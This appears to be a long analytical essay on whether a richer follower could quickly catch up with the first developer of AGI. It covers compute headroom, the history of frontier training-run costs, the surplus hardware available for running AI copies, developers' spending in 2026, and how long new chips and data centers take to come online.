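A better objection is that the first AGI doesn't have to be efficient. The brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on modest hardware, but a developer with a huge data center might get there earlier with a clumsy algorithm and a lot of compute. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes considered the related claim that the first AGIs will be barely human-level on the world's biggest clusters. In the 2025 post, he answers a similar argument, which he associates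 with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that scale, speed and large numbers of copies could make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level, in which case they couldn't provide a sudden boost afterward.

Byrnes replies that this requires some other weakness that takes a long time to fix, and he can't think of one. He expects the new kind of AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with at most about 30 person-years of research. In a July 2026 addition to his post, he argues that much of the slow, steady improvement in language-model algorithms comes from their dependence on data and compute, and he does not expect a brain-like AGI to share that dependence.

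It's hard to say much more for this view than that it is a real possibility. Nobody has a working example of the algorithm, and the systems that have come closest to AGI have all used a lot of compute. But the view is consistent with scaling laws, which describe how a particular type of model improves and cannot rule out a better type.

### Waiting for cheap machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought hardware was the bottleneck, but he still expected the first human-level AI to run on a small computer. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. The best supercomputers then could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but he thought nobody would use one to do what any person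 can do. He therefore thought AI would have to wait until hardware that could match the brain cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

If Moravec had been right, followers would have had plenty of room to use more computing power, since anyone willing to pay $20 million could have bought 20,000 of the $1,000 machines.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked why AI researchers didn't pool their money if computing power was what held them back. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1% of research sites would make each of those sites 100 times as powerful, which was worth about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. He also doubted that a few researchers could do enough trial and error, however good their computers were.

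In the same exchange, Moravec gave an example with 1,000 researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year and use a computer that costs another $100,000 a year. If the price of computing halves every year, those computers become powerful enough for AGI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million supercomputers would have had enough power in year 14, if so few people could make all the discoveries. So in the ordinary case of 1,000 researchers, AGI first runs on a $100,000 computer in a field that spends $200 million a year, 2,000 times as much.

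Sandberg's two answers leave out the possibility that hardware is scarce for each researcher even though society as a whole could afford far more. The first AGI would then use as much hardware as its developer could afford, but a richer rival could still outspend that developer by a wide margin.

Another commenter, David Villa, asked Moravec why nobody would spend $20 million to get close to human-level AI, when $30 million or $40 million might take it further. Moravec thought it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that funders saw no sign it would pay off. He compared AI to atomic physics, which got little money until the atomic bomb showed what the field could do.

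Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, recalls that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but only $1 million machines in the 1970s, as their funding declined. Computing got cheaper at about the same rate, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS for 30 years. Chess was the main exception. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, large computer companies lent researchers their most powerful machines because of the game's prestige. The chess chips in Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, which was about as powerful as the largest supercomputers of the time.

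Moravec's prediction about funders turned out to be wrong. According to Lockwood's *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), Microsoft spent billions on a supercomputer for OpenAI when it was still a hypothesis that a massive model would be far better. The result was GPT-4. Lockwood calls his history partly extrapolation and opinion, and OpenAI's earlier, smaller models had already given Microsoft some reason for confidence. Still, Microsoft paid for the machine long before anyone had an AGI. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

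### Why a rich developer might still build a small prototype

A company that spends billions on compute does not spend it all on one idea. For at least three reasons, its first AGI might cost much less than the company could afford.

Researchers usually try new ideas on a small scale. For example, the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google researchers trained the paper's larger model on eight Nvidia chips in three and a half days, using about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and it set a new record in machine translation. DeepMind, which Alphabet also owned, had run AlphaGo on as many as 280 graphics chips the year before, so Alphabet could clearly have paid for a much larger experiment.

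The first transformer only translated text and did a few other language tasks. Gemini Ultra, which could do a far wider range of work, took several million times as much compute. The transformer is therefore good evidence that the first version of a new idea needs little compute, but rather poor evidence that the first AGI will. Developers spent years scaling the transformer up, and used a lot of the headroom for more compute in the process. A follower would still have that headroom only if the small experiment itself produced an AGI, or came close enough that a single larger run would produce one.

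Managers may also doubt that an idea deserves more hardware. The success of GPT-4 made it much easier to fund larger language models, but it may have made things harder for alternatives. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to struggle for attention and money until it can do something that language models can't. That would keep its early versions small even inside a very rich company.

Finally, most of a developer's chips are already in use. In Gan's model, serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety all share the same chips, and a lab at full speed puts half of its compute into stronger models. If a new idea gets 1% of that half, it runs on 0.5% of the developer's chips, and the developer could give it 200 times as much compute without buying more chips.

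The developer would have to disappoint its customers and cancel other projects, but an AGI would be a very good reason to do so. This weakens the old argument, because a large company can put more of its own computing power into the AGI first, and a follower of the same size that learns the recipe can only match the increase. The argument applies mainly when the first developer is small and the follower is much richer.

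### The hardware left over after training

Even if training uses a developer's whole budget, the chips are still available afterwards. Holden Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, on his blog Cold Takes, assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second. The compute used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

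The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took:

copies at once = training compute / (length of training × compute per copy per second).

If training took half a year, the same hardware could run about 630 million copies at once. If it took a full year, the hardware would be half as large and could run about 315 million.

Karnofsky's figures come from a report that relied partly on comparisons with the brain, but another estimate can be based on language models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The compute used for training could therefore run the model on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

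Suppose a model trains on 100 trillion tokens over three months. In the next three months, the same hardware can process 300 trillion. The table shows how much work that is if a person works 2,000 hours a year. The first two rows use the range that Epoch AI gave for GPT-5 on software tasks, and the others assume that the first AGI has to think longer.

| Tokens for one hour of human work | Years of human work in three months | Equivalent human staff |
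|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.5 million | 6 million |
| 1 million | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| 10 million | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 million | 1,500 | 6,000 |

Epoch AI used a different method and got an estimate close to the first row. It compared the number of tokens OpenAI could process in a day with the number a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing, and got about 7 million digital workers. These workers could do only the limited set of tasks GPT-5 could handle. The real numbers would be lower than those in the table, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one.

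Long thinking could shrink the surplus much further. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* suggests that very complex problems may require thousands or even hundreds of thousands of times more compute than earlier ways of running a model. An AGI that needed 100,000 times as many tokens as the first row would give its developer a staff of only 60. This case is pessimistic, since GPT-5 already did a good deal of thinking, but a staff of 60 would fall far short of the advantage Karnofsky describes.

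The first AGI could need a lot of compute to run, because developers may be able to trade training compute for running compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a model in which a system with half the training compute does equally well if it uses twice the compute when it runs. A developer that does not yet have enough compute for the full training run might therefore do a run a tenth of the size and let each copy think ten times as long. This would get it an AGI sooner, so a developer that badly wants to be first has a strong reason to make the trade, as far as the available methods allow. But the hardware for the smaller run could support only a hundredth as many copies. Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years would become 3 million, or 30,000 if the developer traded away a factor of 100 instead of 10.

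The surplus may grow quickly afterward, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the compute available for running models grows about 2.5 times. If developers used both gains entirely to run more copies, they would have 25 times as many after a year, so 60,000 copies would become 1.5 million.

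Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027, a leading company could use just 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. This would first require large improvements in algorithms.

All of this helps the leader first. Even if training used all of a very large budget, the leader would have thousands or millions of AI workers the next day, while a follower without the model would first have to train its own. In the worked example from the first section, the leader would probably soon be faster than a real-time project.

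### If the money is gone

The calculation assumes that the leader can still use its hardware. A company that owns its chips can, and only has to pay for electricity and staff. But a company that rented chips for the training run may have no money left. If training took 99% of its budget, it can afford to run the model on only about 1% of the compute that trained it.

How much this matters depends on the surplus. With Karnofsky's figures, 1% is still enough to run 3 million copies for a year. With 10 million tokens for each hour of human work, as in the third row of the table, 1% is enough for about 150 years of human work, which is equivalent to having a good research team but hardly an overwhelming one.

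Karnofsky has given two answers to this objection. First, a developer that raised money for a speculative project should be able to raise at least as much again once the project has produced a human-level AI. Second, compute keeps getting cheaper, so someone will soon have twice the resources that the training took, which is enough to train the model and then run a huge number of copies. The Cold Takes post adds that the AIs could earn money and use it to rent more hardware.

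His first answer is convincing when applied to most leaders. It's hard to imagine investors paying for the attempt and then refusing to pay to use a working AGI. They might hesitate if a government had stopped the developer from using its system, or if the system was so expensive to run that it couldn't earn back its costs. In his second answer, he doesn't say who that someone will be, and it could just as easily be a follower as the leader.

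The leader might also hold back deliberately. The Cold Takes post considers a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the available hardware, leaving, in Shulman's words, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Anyone who could get a copy of the AI and rent a lot of computing power could then create many AIs, use them to make money and do research, and pay for still more. Here the second premise holds even if the leader spent heavily on training, because running the AI takes far less compute than the world has.

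## What frontier AI projects have spent on compute

Nobody knows what kind of system the first AGI will be, so we can't settle the second premise by theory alone. But we can check how much of the available money developers spent on earlier record-setting systems by comparing each system's training cost with two larger amounts. The first is what investors or buyers put up for the developer at around that time. The second is what a very large technology company spent in a year on research, buildings and equipment. No company would put all of that into one model, so the second amount is an upper limit on what a rich follower could have paid.

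### From AlexNet to GPT-3

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained AlexNet in five or six days on two gaming chips that cost about $500 each. A few months later, Google paid $44 million for the company he and his two co-authors founded. Google spent about $10 billion on research and capital in 2012, ten million times the price of the two chips. Almost any company could have paid for a much larger system, but few people expected neural networks to work so well.

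OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, several hundred thousand times as much as AlexNet. Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, estimated that training it would cost at least $4.6 million at the lowest prices then available. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about 200 times that estimate.

### A forecast of projects 100 times larger

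In July 2020, the researcher Andy Jones asked in *Are we in an AI overhang?* why nobody had trained a much bigger model. He thought developers could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than any that existed, and that GPT-3 would prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months."

Jones's main evidence was the size of corporate budgets. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for computing and perhaps another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital. Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that he thought was much further from market. He therefore found it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion on a scaled-up GPT-3.

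Jones also thought computing could become much cheaper. The $5 million estimate implied a price of about $1,000 for a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Gaming chips could in theory do the same work for $25. Jones doubted that anyone could reach that price in practice, since GPT-3 would have been built much sooner if they could.

Jones considered several possible obstacles to larger training runs. GPT-3's chips were worth about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centers in a quarter, so a few projects 100 times the size could use up the whole supply. Nvidia would struggle to make more within months. Connecting 500,000 chips might also be much harder than connecting 500. And because no patent or copyright protects a trained model, companies with similar models might compete away each other's profits, which would make a billion-dollar run a poor investment. Jones doubted this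 last problem because there was so much human work for the models to replace.

He expected spending per model to rise 100 to 1,000 times in the very near term, to about $1 billion. If a model of that size was clearly better than people at a wide range of economic activities, he thought investors might pay for another 1,000-fold increase, up to $1 trillion. He compared that amount to the Apollo program's share of the American economy.

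### What happened to the forecast

Nine months later, no company had announced a run close to 100 times the size of GPT-3's. Jones called his post shrill and said reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model 10 times larger within 18 months, but thought a 100-fold increase in that time was very unlikely.

He still thought companies could run AI projects on far larger budgets, but he wrote that the people who controlled those budgets were much harder to convince than he had expected. GPT-3 had changed his own views so much that he switched careers to work on AI safety, and he had assumed others would react similarly. He knew of nobody else who had done the same.

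The larger runs came later. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August. It never published the amount of compute, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, some 65 times GPT-3's. If that counts as roughly 100 times, the first run of that size came 25 months after Jones's forecast. The first run to clearly exceed 100 times GPT-3's compute was Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, 41 months after the forecast.

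Spending on training took even longer to reach Jones's level of a hundred times GPT-3's cost, or $460 million, and probably didn't get there until 2024 or 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That is only about 20 times as much as GPT-3, and it may include more than the final run. Newer chips gave OpenAI roughly three times as many operations per dollar.

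### Why richer companies held back

Google had invented the transformer and had far more money than OpenAI, so a reader of Jones's post asked why Google hadn't already trained such a model in private. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that the leaders of Google's two AI labs didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple neural networks become very capable if developers make them large enough.

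In Gwern's account, Google Brain was too practical to spend a lot of money on something as speculative as scaling. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by copying the human brain one part at a time, and it would have to invent and refine each part. It was in no hurry because it had secure funding from Google. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff and couldn't have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's methods, so it had a good reason to bet on scaling. Gwern thought competitors could copy OpenAI's work fairly easily if they wanted to, but lacked "the courage of their convictions."

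Gwern later added that GPT-3 had reached only the limit of what a company's computer scientists could spend from an ordinary research budget. Anything much larger would cost far more, though still only about a tenth of what a drug company might lose on a failed drug.

This was an outsider's view of what executives believed, but later events support much of it. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022) predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. A later note calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity created what Gwern calls a "Sputnik moment". Google's chief executive merged the company's two AI labs and had them concentrate on a competitor, Gemini. Google announced Gemini Ultra about a year after ChatGPT's release. Google could have afforded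 such a model all along, so the main change was in what its managers believed.

Disbelief was only one reason for the delay. Chips improved between 2020 and 2023, and engineers learned to connect more of them. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A company that had spent $500 million on a much larger version of GPT-3 in 2020 would probably have wasted much of its compute.

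This history gives the catch-up argument mixed support. Jones was right that the headroom existed, which is all the second premise requires. But the companies that could have used it took years to do so, and OpenAI kept its lead in the meantime despite having much less money. A working AGI would presumably persuade executives faster than GPT-3 did, since the first evidence for GPT-3 was a research paper that many readers found disappointing. ChatGPT is probably a better guide to how rivals would react to an AGI that the public could use. If the leader kept its AGI secret, or if outsiders thought the demonstrations were exaggerated, followers might hesitate again.

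### The largest runs since GPT-4

Developers have published less about their costs since GPT-4. In June 2024 Amodei suggested that current models cost about $100 million to train. If so, the cost of an ordinary frontier run had hardly risen in two years. The largest runs were already growing, though. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is about 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3, so the thousandfold increase Jones had thought possible in the very near term took five years.

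Renting the hardware for a run of that size would cost about $700 million, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its theoretical maximum speed. xAI raised $10 billion in debt and equity in the month it released Grok 4, about 14 times that cost. The corresponding ratio for GPT-3 was about 200.

No developer has published the cost of its largest run in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos might owe some of its ability to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. If so, Anthropic got ahead by using up some of its room to increase compute further. But Todd calls Mythos a single data point, and there are other possible explanations for the improvement.

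A rough estimate for 2026 has to start from what whole companies spend, because that is better known. The estimate also requires knowing how much of a company's compute goes to the runs that produce its models.

### How much of the research budget goes to final runs

A final training run is the one that produces a released model. Before that run, a developer pays for smaller-scale experiments, artificial training data and models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs, including the one for GPT-4.5.

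Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether other companies were similar. They could do so because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. The companies didn't say how much of this went to final runs, but they had published most of their models. Denain and Wu took estimates of the operations used to train each model and converted them to dollars:

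cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Most of the calculations use the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second. For example, a run that uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 25% utilization takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour.

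Neither utilization nor price is known exactly. Denain and Wu assumed that utilization in the main part of training was between 15% and 35% and that a chip cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour. Over those ranges, the estimated cost of the same model varies from about $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the result could vary. They also allowed for the delay between spending and release by comparing each period's research spending with models that came out about a quarter later.

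| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | If all of it went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 times as much |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 times as much |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 times as much |

All three companies spent less than half of their research compute on final training runs, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times either of the others'. But three companies are a very small sample, and the estimates for each are uncertain. The share MiniMax spent on final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% (plausible range 6% to 24%). Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out research on hardware it owned, so its true share may be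 lower than 12.3%.

The percentages are shares of spending rather than of operations. Chips are often idle during research because a job has failed or someone has to find a bug, while engineers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. If a dollar of research bought half as many operations as a dollar of final training, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI put into final training would have bought about 17% of the operations.

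The last column of the table shows how much more a company could spend on final training runs without increasing its research budget. In principle, OpenAI could have spent ten times as much on its final runs in 2024 without raising any money, by stopping all other research. That would have been strange for GPT-4.5, since developers learn what to train next from experiments. It might make more sense when AGI seems close, for both the leader and its followers.

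A follower that already knows how to build the system has to pay only for the final training run. Judging by OpenAI's spending in 2024, one that has to repeat the research would need about ten times as much. In its 2024 financial year, Microsoft spent about $74 billion on research and capital, which is about 150 times what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 but only 15 times what it spent on all research compute. So the second premise is much stronger if the third, that others can learn how to build the system, is also true.

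### What whole companies spend

Spending on all compute, including the chips that serve customers, has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's total at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, which started from a much higher level. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

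Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than the company seems to have planned. In April 2026, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running models. If OpenAI's share was $50 billion, that left about $15 billion for Anthropic. By the end of September, Anthropic had already spent $18.8 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic's quarterly spending nearly tripled, from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $9.9 billion in the third.

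Some of that increase went to higher prices rather than more computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic got $5.0 billion of its compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing. The company gave this as one of two main reasons for its loss, along with charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A follower in a hurry would probably have to pay high prices too, so each dollar it spent would buy less compute than the leader's did.

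Most compute spending goes to research. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 went to research and less than a third went to serving customers.

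These figures allow a guess at the cost of the largest run of 2026. If OpenAI uses half of its $50 billion for research, as it did in 2025, and final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of that, its final runs for the year would cost between $2.4 billion and $5.7 billion in total. It released several models in 2026, so the most expensive run might have cost between $1 billion and $3 billion. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, since the shares come from earlier years and smaller budgets.

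### What developers and their backers could pay

In 2020 the developer with the best language model was a small company that depended on a much richer one, but that has changed. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026. Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) found from the company's filing that at the end of June it had more cash than any other company except Google, Berkshire Hathaway and the banks.

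A leading developer can also finance compute with debt. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for the project. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying.

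The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection, and its lenders are repaid last. They charged 8.5% interest, while most of the protected debt pays 5.75%. So investors were willing to rely on Anthropic's future payments, but they wanted a higher return, and they lent far more when an established company shared the risk. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. If that is right, a follower would need an advantage over the leader other than access to money.

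The largest technology companies are still richer. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the giant cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Some of this goes to power contracts, leases and the upkeep of existing systems. If five companies split the total equally, each would spend about $140 billion.

### Headroom in 2020 and now

The yearly budgets in the table are for Google in 2012, a typical technology giant in 2020 by Jones's estimate, Microsoft in its 2022 and 2025 financial years, and an average hyperscaler in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes research, so it is probably too low.

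| Largest or best-known run | Cost | Money from investors or buyers | Ratio to cost | A giant's yearly budget | Ratio to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | $1,000 | $44 million | 44,000 | $10 billion | 10 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million | $1 billion | 200 | $40 billion | 9,000 |
| GPT-4 (2022) | $100 million | $10 billion | 100 | $48 billion | 500 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $700 million | $10 billion | 14 | $97 billion | 140 |
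| Largest run of 2026 (estimate) | $1–3 billion | $65 billion | 20–65 | $140 billion | 50–140 |

Headroom for a single training run is much smaller than it was in 2020. A tech giant's yearly budget was about 9,000 times the cost of a frontier run then, and is around 100 times the cost now. Most of that fall had happened by the time OpenAI trained GPT-4. The ratio may have changed little since 2025, because the giants' budgets have also been growing fast. Developers themselves probably have more headroom than xAI had in 2025, since investors now give them much larger sums.

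A factor of 100 is still large. A company that knew how to build the first AGI and had to pay for only one training run could in principle make that run many times larger than the leader's, but it would need to have the chips in one place and stop using them for other things.

Rivals have far less room to outspend a whole company's compute budget. In 2023, Microsoft's research and capital budget was about 130 times what Anthropic spent on compute. By late 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and an average hyperscaler's AI investment was less than four times as much. For OpenAI, at $50 billion, the ratio was a little under three. These ratios overstate the hyperscalers' advantage, because they build many of their data centers for OpenAI and Anthropic to rent, and can't use that capacity for their own AGI projects without taking it away from those customers.

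OpenAI and Anthropic have also been closing the spending gap with the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) found that the hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, growing by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown by a factor of three to four a year. Together they now spend about an eighth of what the hyperscalers do, and at those rates they would catch up in about three years.

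Growth in spending will probably slow, judging by OpenAI's own plans. Muppidi, in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*, reported that OpenAI projected spending about $235 billion on training and running models through 2028. Subtracting $50 billion for 2026 leaves at most $185 billion for the following two years, enough for spending to grow about 1.5-fold each year. Actual spending could exceed the projection, as Anthropic's did in 2026, but if the projection is about right, headroom would stop shrinking and stay near its present level.

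A government could pay more than any company. Jones's Apollo-sized program of $1 trillion would be 20 times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 and several hundred times the cost of the year's largest training run. No government has yet attempted to spend on that scale in AI. For now, the United States and perhaps China look like the only followers that could outspend a leading developer by a very wide margin on everything, including research.

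All of these figures come from systems built by scaling up known methods. If the first AGI is instead a cheap prototype of the kind Byrnes expects, its headroom could be as large as AlexNet's. If it comes from current companies and methods, a hyperscaler-sized rival might have about four times the leader's compute. On Gan's assumption about returns to research compute, that rival would progress only twice as fast as the leader. In the worked example from the first section, it would need six months to close a six-month lead even if it started at once, and 30 months if it first had to wait a year for its hardware.

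## How quickly money can be turned into compute

The last example assumed a year-long wait. A follower's actual wait, d in the catch-up formula, depends on where it gets its chips. It can take them from its own customers, rent ones another company is already running, install new ones in a finished building, or build a new data center with its own power supply.

### Moving chips away from customers

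A developer that already sells AI services has chips installed and powered. To use them for research, it mostly has to stop serving customers and load different software. That should take days or weeks, so d is close to zero.

Developers can gain only a limited amount of research compute by dropping customers, though. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, so dropping every customer would have roughly doubled that amount. Patel, who founded the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*) that a leading developer typically uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models it releases and 40% for customers. On his figures, dropping every customer could increase compute for research and development about 1.7-fold.

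Some of the chips that serve customers may also be out of the developer's control. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may not be able to switch that compute to research. This compute was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

Dropping customers is expensive too. Patel estimates that leading developers earn $30 million to $40 million a year per megawatt of computing capacity, so taking a gigawatt from customers could cost a developer $30 billion to $40 billion a year. Investors might accept that loss if an AGI were close. Patel thinks developers were already starting to shift compute toward research in mid-2026.

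A company with other large businesses has more compute it could move to its AI lab. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and its AI lab, DeepMind, used about 1.6 million of them. Giving DeepMind all of them would have multiplied its compute by about 2.5. But about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which has its own customers.

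### Renting chips that are already running

Developers can rent small amounts of compute almost immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that Google Cloud customers can reserve up to about a thousand chips between six hours and three days ahead. However, a leading developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

Anthropic rented that many in May 2026. In an earlier interview, Patel said that Amodei had been cautious about buying compute because he feared bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis. It said this would give it more than 220,000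 Nvidia chips "within the month," as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic was using them by June 1, so d was about one month.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The full fee comes to $15 billion a year, more than the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 cost to build. It also covers some capacity at a second site, Colossus 2, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The price was still high. Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, and says SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million.

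A follower could not count on finding a similar deal. Colossus 1 was available because SpaceXAI could train its own models at Colossus 2. SpaceX could also build before it had a customer, whereas most cloud companies, Patel explains, sign up a customer first because they need the customer's commitment to borrow the money.

The rental was also small compared with what Anthropic already had. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has 276,000 H100-equivalents, about 23% of the 1.19 million that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back if it wanted them for its own AGI project.

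### Installing chips in a finished building

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery. According to Epoch AI, it needed only weeks by late 2025.

A follower that doesn't have the chips must also wait for them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a large order takes about half a year. Meta, for example, took six months to add 10,000 A100 chips to a supercomputer. Including installation, d is about seven to nine months, and the shortages of 2026 may have made it longer.

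Suitable buildings can also be hard to find. On CoreWeave's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said there was plenty of power but too few "powered shells," buildings that have electricity and outer walls but no finished interior (Constellation Research, *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*). When everything is in place, capacity can grow quickly. CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts in the second quarter of 2026, well above the 340 megawatts at Colossus 1 (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*, 2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave had sold out by then, so a newcomer could not have rented any of it.

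### Building a new data center

Colossus 1 is the best-known example of fast construction. xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, had the site's first 100,000 chips working after 122 days, in a former Electrolux building. According to Epoch AI's timeline, work started in April 2024, and the site reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and 276,000 in July. xAI therefore spent 15 months building capacity that Anthropic later took one month to rent.

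Larger sites take longer. The developer Crusoe planned to have 1.2 gigawatts running in 2026 at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, two years after construction began. Quartz (2026) reports that Epoch AI expected five data centers of at least a gigawatt to open during 2026, with Colossus 2 the fastest at a projected 12 months. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large projects Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

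Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for building the shell in most American markets and a national average of four years for getting power.

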